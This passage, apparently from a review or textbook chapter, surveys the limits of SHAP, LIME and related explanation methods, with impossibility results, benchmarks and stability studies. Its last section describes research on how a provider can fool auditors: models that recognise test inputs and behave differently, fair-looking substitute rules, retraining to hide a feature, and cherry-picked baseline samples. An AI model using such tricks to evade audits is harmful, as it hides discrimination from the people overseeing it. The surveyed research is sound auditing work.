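Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem applies only to methods that are complete and linear. A plain gradient, for example, is not covered, and it would correctly show Model A rising and Model B falling at $z = 0$. Günther and colleagues, in a paper first posted in August 2025 and revised in November 2026, asked more broadly whether an explanation produced by any method gives its reader information about how the model treats other cases.

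Imagine that the refused woman knows that the bank's model is a decision tree and that it gave her a score of 0.90. In principle she could list every decision tree that gives her 0.90. The explanation then lets her cross off the trees that would have produced a different explanation. Günther and colleagues call an explanation non-trivial if she can cross off at least one tree, but that alone may teach her nothing about anyone's score. They call it informative if it also rules out some pattern of predictions. To check this, take a random group of other applicants and write down every combination of scores that the trees on her list could give them. The explanation is informative if, with some positive probability, the shortened list can no longer produce all of those combinations. In their notation,

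$$\Pr_S\bigl(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}|_S \subsetneq \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}|_S\bigr) > 0,$$

where $S$ is the random group, $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$ is the list of models that agree with her score, and $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ is the list of those that also agree with her explanation. The bar $|_S$ means that only the predictions for that group count.

The standard for an informative explanation is low, since it only has to narrow down how the model could behave for a tiny set of people very similar to the person receiving it. Being informative is also different from being faithful, because an explanation that merely repeats the score is perfectly faithful but uninformative.

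SHAP nevertheless fails when the trees can be of any depth. The woman's SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for hybrid applications, which share at least one detail with hers and take the rest from other people. A tree of unlimited depth can put a tiny box around each of a thousand other applicants and assign any score inside it. If those applicants all differ from her at least slightly in every detail, none of the boxes needs to contain a hybrid. The tree can then adjust its scores elsewhere to restore the average. Her explanation therefore rules out none of the scores those thousand people might have received.

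This argument assumes that features vary continuously, so two applicants almost never have exactly the same value. Real applicants often share values, such as zero missed payments, and the theorem does not directly cover these cases.

SHAP does pass the test on trees whose depth has a known limit. A tree of depth three, for example, has at most eight leaves, and each leaf gives one score. If the woman and seven other applicants all have different scores, those scores use up all eight leaves. The tree then cannot be adjusted to match the reported SHAP values as well, so the explanation rules out some combinations of scores that were possible before it was given.

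But passing may not mean much. A tree of depth 20 can have over a million leaves, in which case the same argument rules nothing out for groups smaller than about a million applicants. Günther and colleagues' definition gives only a yes or a no, and they leave how much information an explanation carries to future work. A limit on depth is also less reassuring for gradient boosting, because a sum of hundreds of small trees is equivalent to one far deeper tree.

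The failure can occur even where SHAP seems to work best. In a generalised additive model, SHAP recovers exactly how much each feature's curve adds to the score, relative to that curve's average. But if the curves can jump without limit, knowing what an income of £18,000 adds does not help predict what £18,100 would add.

The other methods that Günther and colleagues examined show a similar division between complicated models and simple ones:

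- Gradients are uninformative about differentiable functions in general, because the slope at one point can change completely a hair's breadth away. They become informative if the reader knows a limit on how fast the slope can change.
- Anchors are rules such as "income under £20,000 and debt over £10,000", reported with the share of matching cases that get the same decision. For trees of unlimited depth, an anchor is informative if that share is 100%, but not if it is anything between zero and 100%.
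- A counterfactual is informative even for very complicated models if it is truly the nearest case with a different outcome, because the reader then knows that everyone closer to her would get the same decision as she did. The heuristic searches in common use do not guarantee this.

Günther and colleagues proved that if one explanation is uninformative in these settings, so is any finite number of them. They count explanations as informative only if they let a reader rule something out with certainty, so a regulator who sees ten thousand SHAP explanations may still reasonably form a view about what the model probably does.

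Günther and colleagues think explanations can still serve as rough guides for a developer who is exploring data or looking for bugs, but that people in high-stakes settings expect conclusions they can rely on. They propose giving the reader of an explanation more information, such as how complex the model is or how stable it is around her case. They conjecture that a model can have useful explanations of this kind for every case only if it is already simple. If they are right, this supports Rudin's argument for simple models, since post-hoc explanations would be fully dependable only for simple models, which need them least.

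### Useful advice cannot always be stable

People often want an explanation to tell them what to change. They also expect similar people to get similar explanations. A bank that gave two nearly identical applicants opposite advice would look arbitrary. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2023) proved in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that no attribution method can meet both expectations for every model.

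An explanation method is called recourse sensitive if it points a person in a direction that would achieve her goal whenever some change within her reach would do so. It is called robust if a small change in the person's details never makes its explanation change abruptly. For any reasonable way of measuring what the person wants, there is a continuous model for which no method has both properties.

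The model can be as simple as $f(x) = x^2$. Suppose that everyone wants to raise their output by at least 1 and can change $x$ by at most 2. Someone at $x = 1$ has to move right, because moving left takes her no further than −1, where the output is the same. Someone at $x = -1$ has to move left. Anyone between −0.75 and 0.75 can succeed in either direction. The explanation must therefore be negative ("left") on the far left and positive ("right") on the far right. If it never jumps, it has to pass through zero in the middle, and the person at that point gets no advice even though moving either way would work. The only way to avoid this is for the advice to jump from "left" to "right" between two almost identical people.

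Fokkema and colleagues found the same failure in a more familiar task, in which a website rejects profile pictures with too little contrast between the person and the background. Van Erven's failed attempts to get a photo accepted for a Dutch railway card inspired the example. For one rejected picture, darkening the background would have been enough to get it accepted. The gradient methods gave every pixel a zero, SHAP gave every pixel a barely visible negative value, and one version of LIME gave every pixel a large positive value. None of these explanations helped, because making the whole picture lighter or darker by the same amount doesn't improve the contrast.

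Exact counterfactuals always give usable advice, so by the theorem they must sometimes be unstable. The advice changes abruptly where two remedies are equally close. A lender might advise one applicant to earn more and her almost identical colleague to borrow less. Both explanations would be true, but a test built on the prediction assumption would count the difference as a fault in the method.

Fokkema and colleagues expect the conflict to arise for most non-trivial models in practice, including decision trees and neural networks. It does not arise for linear classifiers or, more generally, when any blend of two approved applications would also be approved. Exact ties between remedies are rare, but many people may be close enough to a tie to notice the jump. When a provider has to choose, Fokkema and colleagues would put useful advice ahead of stability. They suggest avoiding the conflict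 by giving people several or all of the directions that would work. This would also make it harder for a bank to pick the most convenient of several true explanations.

Retraining can cause instability too. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) considers pairs of features that carry nearly the same information, such as gross and take-home pay. If the two features play symmetrical roles in the data, any model that relies more on gross pay has an equally accurate counterpart that relies more on take-home pay, with the attributions swapped. In simulations with two equally influential features, their ranking flipped about half the time. If an applicant is told that gross pay counted most against her, that may reflect which of two equally accurate models the bank happened to train.

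### SHAP scores for irrelevant features

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva criticise SHAP most directly, arguing that it can rank features that play no part in a decision above the features that determine it. In *Explainability is Not a Game*, they give the example of a small college that uses a model to predict how many extracurricular activities each student will take up. The model's inputs are whether the student is an honours student, whether her home is urban, and whether she studies humanities, arts or science. It predicts one activity for every honours student. For non-honours students, it predicts seven for arts students from urban homes, four for other arts students, and zero for the rest.

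The model predicts one activity for an honours student from a city who studies science. Her honours status is the whole reason, because changing anything else about her would not change the prediction. But SHAP gives honours status a score of exactly zero. The table shows the calculation, which uses the Shapley formula and gives equal weight to every possible kind of student.

| Already known | Expected prediction | Once honours status is known | Honours status adds | Weight |
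|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.417 | 1 | −0.417 | 1/3 |
| Urban home | 1.667 | 1 | −0.667 | 1/6 |
| Science | 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 | 1/6 |
| Urban home and science | 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 | 1/3 |

The weighted contributions of her honours status cancel out. Her subject gets −0.5 and her urban home gets about +0.08, so both appear to matter more than honours status, which decided the prediction. If the college's model predicted three and two activities for the arts students instead of seven and four, honours status would rank first, with about 0.28, even though the predictions for honours students would stay the same.

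In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) use a strict definition of relevance. A set of features guarantees a prediction if nothing else can change the prediction while those features keep their values. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set from which no feature can be dropped without losing the guarantee. They proved that for any number of features from four upwards, there are yes-or-no models in which an irrelevant feature gets the largest score. In their four-feature example, the irrelevant feature scores 0.17 and each of the three relevant ones scores −0.12.

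They also examined every non-constant yes-or-no function of four yes-or-no features. In more than 99% of these functions, an irrelevant feature got a nonzero score in at least one case. In over 55%, an irrelevant feature outscored a relevant one, and in 1.9% an irrelevant feature had the highest score. These percentages give equal weight to every function, including many that amount to arbitrary tables of answers. Training tends to produce more orderly models, so the percentages are not estimates of how often SHAP misleads bank customers.

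Huang and Marques-Silva disclose that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS did not accept their 2023 paper. But its arithmetic is easy to check, and the disagreement is over what SHAP is supposed to measure. A defender could say that SHAP explains why the student's prediction of 1 is below the average of 1.417. Her subject matters to that comparison because the highest predictions all go to arts students. But few readers would understand the scores this way, and some of the method's advocates have described it differently. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) cites an influential 2010 paper in which Strumbelj and Kononenko promised that a feature with no influence on the prediction would get a score of zero.

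A different definition of the "winnings" can remove the problem. Suppose a group of features wins 1 if fixing them guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. Honours status then gets the full 1, and the student's subject and home get zero. In the four-feature example, the three relevant features get a third each and the irrelevant one gets nothing. These are still Shapley values, because the rule for dividing the winnings has not changed. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* proposes a new definition of SHAP scores that avoids all the known misleading cases, and changes to existing software that remove some of them with negligible slowdown. The counterexamples therefore count against the usual definition of SHAP, not against Shapley values in general.

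Readers can also mistake an explanation of the model for an explanation of the world. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reviews proofs that SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and counterfactuals all give importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the outcome but help a model correct its other inputs. For example, a medical model might use the temperature of the laboratory to adjust a blood reading. An attribution that includes the temperature is faithful because the model uses it, but a doctor would be wrong to conclude that room temperature is related to the disease.

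### What worst-case proofs leave open

Most of these theorems prove only that some large class of models contains a bad one, not that a particular bank's model is bad or that bad models are common. A lender can also deliberately rule out some bad models. If it builds its model so that a higher income can never lower the score, a reversal like the one between Models A and B can't happen with income, and the applicant doesn't need SHAP to know which way income affects the score.

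But she has to know about that restriction. An applicant who receives only a list of numbers cannot tell whether the model is smooth and simple or full of sudden reversals, because the same numbers may fit both. A provider who relies on the model being well behaved should therefore show that it is. The bank could run its model on incomes somewhat above and below hers and report the results, which is the direct approach Bilodeau and colleagues recommend.

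Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, propose a ten-item checklist for researchers who publish attributions. They argue that an attribution has meaning only relative to its mathematical assumptions, including the baseline and the way the software alters the inputs, so researchers should report those assumptions. Reporting them would let an expert reader work out what the numbers measure, though it would not make SHAP informative about a very complicated model.

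The proofs also do not cover every kind of explanation or data. Bilodeau and colleagues' main theorem does not apply to LIME in its usual form, which lacks completeness. Günther and colleagues restrict their results to tabular data and leave text and large language models to later work.

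## Tests of explanation methods when nobody is cheating

The impossibility theorems don't show how often explanations made in good faith mislead people about ordinary models. To study that, researchers run an explanation method on a normal model and check the result. They have no list of the model's true reasons to check it against, so each kind of experiment needs its own substitute.

### Scrambling the model

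A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If someone replaces the weights with random numbers, the network can no longer recognise anything, so a faithful explanation of its output should look completely different.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) randomised the weights of a widely used image classifier block by block, starting nearest the output, and compared the saliency maps before and after. Maps from plain gradients and from GradCAM, a related method, changed. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, stayed almost the same even when every weight was random.

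A second test used networks trained to memorise wrong answers, which were made by shuffling the training labels. These networks could only guess on new pictures, yet Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of them. This seems to be because the method mostly picks out edges. An ordinary edge detector, which finds outlines without using any model, produced very similar images. Someone who sees the outline of a bird highlighted will naturally think the network recognised the bird.

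A method that fails this test is no use for finding faults in a model. Passing shows only that the explanation depends on the weights in some way. Even a failure can be disputed, because the result depends on the images used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that Guided Backpropagation passed a modified test, in which each image contained several objects and only one of them determined the label. The 2018 experiments did not include LIME or SHAP, but a version of SHAP for neural networks did respond to scrambled weights in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021).

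### Planting a feature

Experimenters can learn more if they set up the test so that they know what the model relies on. Zhou, Booth and colleagues did this with photographs of birds in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021). Marco Tulio Ribeiro, one of the researchers, is also an inventor of LIME.

1. They took photographs of two similar species and assigned the labels at random, so that nothing about the bird could help to predict the label.
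2. They altered every photograph that had received one of the two labels, for instance by adding a watermark or blurring part of the picture.
3. They trained a network on the result and kept it if it was more than 95% accurate. Such a network must rely on the alteration, because nothing else predicts the label.
4. They measured how much of each explanation's total importance fell on the region that the alteration could affect. For a faithful explanation, the share should be close to 100%.

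Of 100 networks, 70 were accurate enough to use. None of the five explanation methods consistently scored close to 100%. SHAP did best, averaging 69% on regions that covered 40% of the image, where a random map would have scored 40%. The methods often did worse when the network relied on the absence of a watermark than on its presence. A similar weakness in lending would affect applicants a bank refuses because something is missing from their file.

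Zhou and colleagues also planted a signal in beer reviews. They labelled the reviews at random, then changed every article to "the" in the positive ones and to "a" in the negative ones. A network with attention weights learned the pattern and was over 97% accurate. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention, so someone reading the weights would hardly have noticed them.

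In these experiments the tester knows what to look for, but a developer usually doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined that situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained one model to estimate bone age from hand X-rays after adding a hospital tag to all the pre-puberty images. Adding the tag to other X-rays switched the model's prediction to "pre-puberty" more than 85% of the time. They also planted stripes and blurred backgrounds, and repeated the work with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

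Four gradient-based methods highlighted the tag when it was in the picture. Their maps of the faulty bone-age model scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map that marks only the tag, where 1 means identical. But maps of a sound model, which ignored the tag, still scored between 0.46 and 0.61, so a developer could easily mistake the sound model for a faulty one. All the methods did poorly at revealing the blur, and maps of X-rays without the tag gave no clear sign that anything was wrong.

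The same researchers asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, to rate from 1 to 5 how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. When the classifier was faulty and people had not been warned about possible false signals, the median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of three types of explanation. The explanations made people a little more doubtful but did not lead them to reject the model. Among people who had been warned, only those using TCAV rejected it, with a median rating of 2. TCAV measures how much a model relies on a concept the user names, so the user must already suspect a particular concept.

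This study covered only images and did not test LIME or SHAP. LIME did expose the atheism classifier's reliance on "Posting", probably because an odd word in a short list is easier to notice than a faint blur. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) uses a different measure and argues that some explanations may be effective at finding unknown false signals in images too.

### Why deleting features is a weak test

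Tests that use planted features require doctored data. A common test for a model trained on real data is to delete the features that an explanation ranks highest and see how much the model's score changes. If the explanation is right, the change should be large.

The model still needs a value for each deleted feature, so the tester has to invent one. For instance, replacing the refused woman's debt with the average may produce an unrealistic applicant, like those SHAP creates. The score may then change because the combination of values is strange, not because her real debt mattered. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) give this as a reason why true explanations are hard to obtain for real data. LIME and SHAP also work by altering inputs, so a deletion test may favour whichever method fills the gaps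 the same way as the tester.

Zhou and colleagues point out that the test can also dismiss a factor that was enough to decide the outcome on its own. Suppose a bank refuses anyone with a missed payment or high debts, and an applicant has both. Deleting the missed payment leaves the refusal in place, so the test counts the missed payment as useless.

A variant called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", deletes the features from the whole dataset and trains a new model, so the model is tested on the kind of input it was trained on. But the new model may compensate by relying on other features. If the original used gross pay and the new one does just as well with take-home pay, the test will wrongly suggest that gross pay did not matter to the original.

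In practice, ROAR also does a poor job of distinguishing between methods. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, applied it to data on incomes and on credit-card defaults. Five methods, including LIME and SHAP, all scored roughly 0.4, with differences of less than 0.01. Katakam concludes that the methods identify comparably important features, but the scores would also be this close if ROAR were not sensitive enough to tell good rankings from mediocre ones.

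Miró-Nicolau and colleagues cite a review that counted more than 400 metrics for explanations, and several studies that found many popular ones unreliable.

### LIME and SHAP in recent benchmarks

Katakam also tested the methods on artificial data with 20 features, most of which were noise. A formula determined the right answer for each case, so Katakam could calculate how much each feature contributed to it. The table gives the rank correlation between these true contributions and the ones each method reported, which is 1 if the order is identical and about 0 if it is random. It also gives the share of importance that each method assigned to the noise features.

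| What the formula contained | LIME: correlation | SHAP: correlation | LIME: share on noise | SHAP: share on noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A weighted sum of features | 0.70 | 0.64 | 17% | 16% |
| Curves and a few combinations | 0.36 | 0.51 | 62% | 41% |
| Mostly combinations of two features | 0.23 | 0.47 | 63% | 50% |

LIME did slightly better than SHAP on the simplest task and much worse on the others, as expected of a method that fits straight lines. In the last task, 14 of the 20 features were noise. LIME put 63% of the importance on them, barely better than the 70% they would have received if every feature had been given equal importance.

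These figures need some caution, partly because Katakam was promoting a new method, which had the highest correlation in all three tasks. The true contributions also describe the formula, not the network trained on the data. On the two harder tasks, the network fitted its training data perfectly, including the random errors, but was only about 85% accurate on new cases. It may have used some of the noise, in which case an explanation that attributes its decisions partly to noise is partly right. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues criticise earlier benchmarks for defining the truth independently of the model.

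LIME does not always score lower than other methods. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) scored explanations of many similarly accurate models, on a scale where random explanations again score 0. On Californian house prices, LIME scored 0.71 and SHAP 0.63. When the models predicted wine quality from 11 correlated chemical measurements, LIME scored only 0.31 and SHAP 0.29. The scores depended far more on the data than on the method. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, similarly found across 32 datasets that the complexity of the data and the distribution of the features seemed to affect the quality of explanations most. More accurate models did not always get better explanations.

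SHAP seems to be better at finding which features matter than at showing whether they count for or against a result. *AttributionLab* (2023) tested a version of SHAP on networks whose relevant inputs were known. It located those inputs well but often got their direction wrong. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares SHAP's values with the effects of altering 116 internal features of a language model. The correlation was weak for importance, at 0.26 to 0.28, and there was no reliable relationship for direction. These are unusual uses of SHAP, and a loan model with a dozen inputs may be easier to explain. Still, an error of direction would be serious in a letter that tells an applicant what counted against her.

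### Running the same method twice

LIME creates its altered copies at random, so a second run on the same applicant can produce different coefficients. Researchers measure this by running LIME many times on one case and averaging the rank correlation between every pair of runs, as *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) does for images of documents.

*Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) reports that LIME had poor stability on records of business processes and that SHAP gave more consistent results. LIME's stability depended heavily on the type of model and tended to fall as the records grew longer. The correlation between record length and stability was −0.66 for a neural network and −0.16 for gradient boosting.

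SHAP's explanations can also change between runs. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a woman whose loan application a model rejected with high confidence. In one run, the main factors listed were the loan amount, her existing credit lines and the length of the loan. In the next run, on the same model and application, they were her savings, her current account and her credit history.

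The most likely cause is the baseline. To save time, the software builds it from only a small sample of people, and each run may draw a new sample. Hwang and colleagues used samples of 100, the size in SHAP's own tutorials, and ran SHAP five times per applicant. On a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, the leading feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons between two runs. On two datasets with fewer than 1,000 people each, the usual leading feature ranked first in 96% to 97% of runs. All these figures come from one type of neural network, so they may not apply to the tree-based models that lenders commonly use.

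The SHAP values changed only slightly between runs. But when several features have nearly equal values, a small change can reorder them, and a letter shows the order rather than the values. A provider that checked only whether the values were close would wrongly think the explanation was stable.

Other tests found almost no variation. *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (2026) describes SHAP's values over 50 runs as almost deterministic, and in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) SHAP was perfectly stable on two datasets. A likely reason for the difference is that Hwang and colleagues deliberately redrew the baseline sample each time. A bank can get the same answer every time by fixing the sample, but that only hides the variation between samples.

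Summarising the population as a few typical people also makes SHAP's results steadier. On the large credit dataset, however, in 78% to 90% of comparisons the top three features then differed markedly from those calculated with all the data. Hwang and colleagues recommend running SHAP several times and reporting the spread of results. This is slow, since one run over 9,000 applicants took about 24 hours on a powerful processor.

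### When methods disagree about the same decision

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. Nearly all thought the numbers from different methods could not be compared. They said methods disagreed when they named different top features, ranked the features differently, or gave them opposite directions of effect.

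Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into measures. If one method lists income, debt and age as the top three features, and another lists debt, income and job, they share two features out of three, so feature agreement is 0.67. Rank agreement is 0 because no feature has the same position in both lists.

They then compared LIME, SHAP and four gradient-based methods on four datasets. On news articles, rank agreement over the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On COMPAS data about defendants, which has only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for several defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on German credit data, which has 20 features. On images, LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored whole patches, but two of the gradient methods had a correlation of 0.001 when they scored single pixels.

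A second group of 25 people, from universities and companies, saw pairs of explanations for the COMPAS model and said which they would rely on when the two disagreed. They chose SHAP in 67% of the disagreements in which it appeared. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or how recently it was published, and another third concerned how well an explanation matched their intuition. Relying on intuition favors plausible explanations, so people who choose this way would tend to reject a faithful explanation of a strange model.

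Fourteen of these people had encountered disagreements in their own work. Seven settled them with personal rules of thumb, such as using a favourite method, and five had no way to settle them. Only two suggested using a measure such as fidelity. The sample is tiny, but it suggests the explanation an applicant receives may depend on an analyst's habits. An analyst could also choose a method in bad faith.

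### How defenders reply

Disagreement doesn't prove that any method is wrong, because the methods measure different things. For Model A in the earlier example, a gradient would correctly show that raising $z$ slightly helps, while SHAP would correctly show how far the applicant's score is from the baseline's. Krishna and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and consistently disagreed with Integrated Gradients, which measures change from a baseline. This argument is a better defense of the methods than of their use, because an applicant can't tell from a letter listing "main factors" which of these things was measured.

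Settings account for some of the disagreement too. Sarpong and Commey note that the different weights in LIME and Kernel SHAP lead to different attributions. In *AttributionLab*, LIME's faithfulness depended on how the software divided the image into patches. But better settings would not remove the disagreement. Krishna and colleagues found that the methods still disagreed after they increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing and, for the COMPAS data, calculated SHAP over every possible group of features.

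*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them. Analysts would then not have to choose between methods, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

These methods are easiest to justify as an aid to developers. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* treats explanations as signals to use alongside other ways of debugging and checking a model. A developer who sees "Posting" at the top of a list can delete the word from some posts and see whether the predictions change. Even an unreliable explanation is therefore useful if it sometimes suggests the right thing to check. An applicant can't run the model to check the list.

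Zhou and colleagues recommend testing an explanation method before anyone relies on it. A bank could plant a known rule in a set of training data, such as refusing everyone from one postcode, then train a copy of its model on that data and check whether SHAP ranks the postcode first. Passing the test would not guarantee that SHAP explains the real model faithfully, but failing it would be a good reason not to put SHAP's output in letters to customers.

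## Demonstrations that explanations can be manipulated

A bank can deliberately exploit the weaknesses of explanation methods to hide discrimination. Suppose its model rejects women for loans more often than men with the same finances, and an auditor plans to check the model with LIME or SHAP. Since 2019, researchers have demonstrated several ways the bank could keep gender out of the explanation.

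### Models that recognise a test

LIME and SHAP explain a model partly from its answers to artificial inputs, many of which look nothing like real ones. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built models that exploit this by applying a biased rule to inputs that resemble real people and a harmless rule to inputs that look artificial. The explanation then mostly describes the harmless rule, which the model rarely or never applies to real people. Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *X-Hacking*, compare the trick to carmakers' cheating on emissions tests.

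Slack and colleagues used data on 6,172 defendants in Florida, 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. Their biased rule decided by race alone in the first two datasets and by gender alone in the third, so a faithful explanation would always rank race or gender first. The harmless rule used one or two invented features unrelated to race in the first two datasets, and the size of the repayments relative to income in the third. The table shows how often the explanations failed to rank the true factor first. The last column shows how often the models built to fool SHAP made the same decision as the biased rule.

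| Data | LIME, one harmless feature | SHAP, one harmless feature | SHAP, two harmless features | Decisions unchanged (SHAP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100% | 84% | 67% | 91% |
| Communities | 100% | 100% | 71% | 75% |
| Loan applicants | 91% | 85% | not tested | 80% |

For one defendant, LIME gave race a coefficient of −0.42 before the manipulation and zero afterward, while the invented feature's coefficient rose from zero to 0.42. SHAP was harder to fool completely because its numbers must add up, which tends to spread importance over several features when no single one accounts for the answer.

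The last column shows an important limit. The models built to fool LIME reproduced every biased decision, but those built to fool SHAP sometimes misclassified real cases as artificial test inputs and applied the harmless rule to them. On the communities data, this changed a quarter of the decisions. If the two rules agreed half the time by chance, the model must have misclassified about half of the real communities. A lender that used such a model would lose much of the discrimination it wanted to hide and would decide many real applications on an irrelevant feature.

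The provider also has to guess which method the auditor will use. Models designed to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, and models designed to fool SHAP fooled LIME only some of the time. But if the provider guesses correctly, changing the method's settings does little to help the auditor. Slack and colleagues varied the width of LIME's neighbourhood and the number of typical people in SHAP's baseline, and the manipulation was just as effective.

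This method requires control of the model and a sample of realistic data. Even if the auditor runs the explanation software herself and queries the model with any inputs she likes, she will get the misleading result.

*SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) replicated the experiment on defendants and found that some combinations of LIME and SHAP reveal the bias better than either alone. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) reports a check that detects the manipulation every time. Fixing this weakness may not fix the general problem, though. Günther and colleagues attribute such failures to the limits of explaining complex models one decision at a time, not to bad algorithms. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) similarly describes fairwashing, the use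 of explanations to make an unfair model look fair, as a structural risk of all post-hoc explanations.

### Other points at which a provider can interfere

A provider can also manipulate explanations without a model that recognises tests, by interfering at several other points. These points require different kinds of access and leave the recipient with different evidence.

| What the provider manipulates | What it needs | What the recipient sees |
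|---|---|---|
| The explanation | The ability to query the model | A short list of rules that is not the real model |
| The model's training | Control of training | The real model, which she may be able to query |
| The data given to SHAP | Control of the auditor's sample | The real model, real records and results she can reproduce |
| The choice of model | Freedom to build and compare many models | An accurate model and a correct calculation, but none of the rejected models |
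| The grouping of features | Control of how the explanation presents the data | An ordinary SHAP chart, with ages in bands, for example |
| The reported scores | Control of the scores on their way to the recipient | Genuine scores attached to the wrong people |

### A fair-looking substitute

Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, considered a company that explains its black box by publishing a simple model that approximates it. They wrote a program that searches for short lists of rules that make the same decisions as the black box for most people but treat two groups more equally than the black box does. The company can then choose which of these lists to publish.

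Unfairness here means the gap between two groups in how often they receive a given prediction. For a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000, the gap between men and women was 13 percentage points. The best substitute had a gap of 5.8 points and agreed with the model on 90.8% of people. For a model that predicted reoffending, the substitute reduced the racial gap from 17 points to 8 but agreed with the model on only 74.8% of people. A regulator who required 90% agreement would have accepted the first substitute and rejected the second.

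In the income example, the substitute's errors in the remaining 9% of cases follow a pattern. The substitute can show a smaller gap between men and women than the model does only if it tends to predict a high income for women whom the model rated low, or a low income for men whom the model rated high. It is therefore wrong about the people whose treatment produced much of the gap. An auditing tool that ranks features by importance placed gender second in the original model and last in the substitute.

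A dishonest company can mislead people even more easily when it explains one decision at a time, because the substitute has to match only that decision. Aïvodji and colleagues looked at 2,634 women whom the income model had rated low and whose close neighbours in the data showed a gap between the sexes. For each woman, the program found rules that also rated her low but showed no gap among those neighbours. Measuring fidelity would not expose the deception, since any explanation that repeats the decision has perfect fidelity for that case.

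The substitutes fitted slightly less well for people outside the group they were made for, so a company might have been caught as more people complained. However, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) found that such explanations can also justify a model's later unfair decisions, and even those of other black-box models.

### A retrained model

A substitute model fails if the auditor can compare it with the real one. In *You Shouldn't Trust Me*, Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) changed the real model instead. They trained existing neural networks further, with an added penalty for reacting to small changes in a chosen feature, such as gender. The resulting model may barely react to a slight change in that feature near any real person's data and still give men and women different results, because the penalty doesn't cover the larger change from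 one gender to the other.

The manipulation worked against six explanation methods at once, including LIME, a version of SHAP and Integrated Gradients. In the income data, LIME ranked gender among the five most important features for about 4,000 people before retraining and about 29 afterward. Under SHAP, the number fell from about 3,800 to almost none. The manipulation also worked for people who were not in the training data, and Dimanov and colleagues obtained similar results for ten combinations of dataset and feature.

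The retrained models were 2 to 6 percentage points less accurate on new cases, and 7% to 19% of individual predictions changed. The upper end of that range might be expensive for a lender.

A more serious limit is that retraining did not consistently make the models more or less fair. Some were fairer than the originals on some measures, and in those cases the lower ranking of gender or race may have been partly justified. The retrained models still seem to have used the hidden feature, because they were more accurate than models for which the researchers held that feature constant. The experiment therefore shows that a low ranking is poor evidence of fairness, but it does not show that a company can always hide its discrimination without reducing it.

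Even an accurate explanation can mislead readers about fairness. Dimanov and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that ignores age and decides by another feature. Among five people, it accepts both of the older applicants who deserve acceptance and refuses the only young one who does. An explanation that gave age no importance would be accurate, but a reader would be wrong to take it as proof that the model treats young people fairly.

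### The data given to SHAP

The choice of baseline can change which factor SHAP ranks first, as it did for the refused woman. Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022) showed in *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* that a company can exploit this choice without changing its model.

In one scenario, an auditor already knows that women receive lower scores than men. The company replies that legitimate features, such as experience, account for the difference. To check, the auditor uses SHAP to divide the score gap between the average woman and the average man among the features. A large share for gender itself would mean the model uses it directly. The company says privacy prevents it from sharing everyone's records, so the two sides agree on a sample, which the company selects.

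SHAP's figure for gender is an average over comparisons with individual men, and some of those comparisons make gender look much less important than others do. When the company chooses the sample, it can favour men whose comparisons produce small figures, while keeping the sample's scores close to those of men in general. Every record is real, the model is the one in use, and the auditor gets the same numbers as the company when she runs SHAP.

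Laberge and colleagues ran 46 such manipulations on four datasets. The median reduction in the sensitive feature's importance was about 90% in the datasets on defendants and Portuguese bank customers, and about 50% in those on income and American communities. The auditor had the model's scores for everyone and used statistical tests to compare them with the scores in the sample. The tests consistently failed to detect the fraud.

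The manipulation works only if the auditor lets the company choose the sample. It also works only on versions of SHAP that ignore correlations between features, as most versions in the standard software do. The main experiments hid only one sensitive feature at a time.

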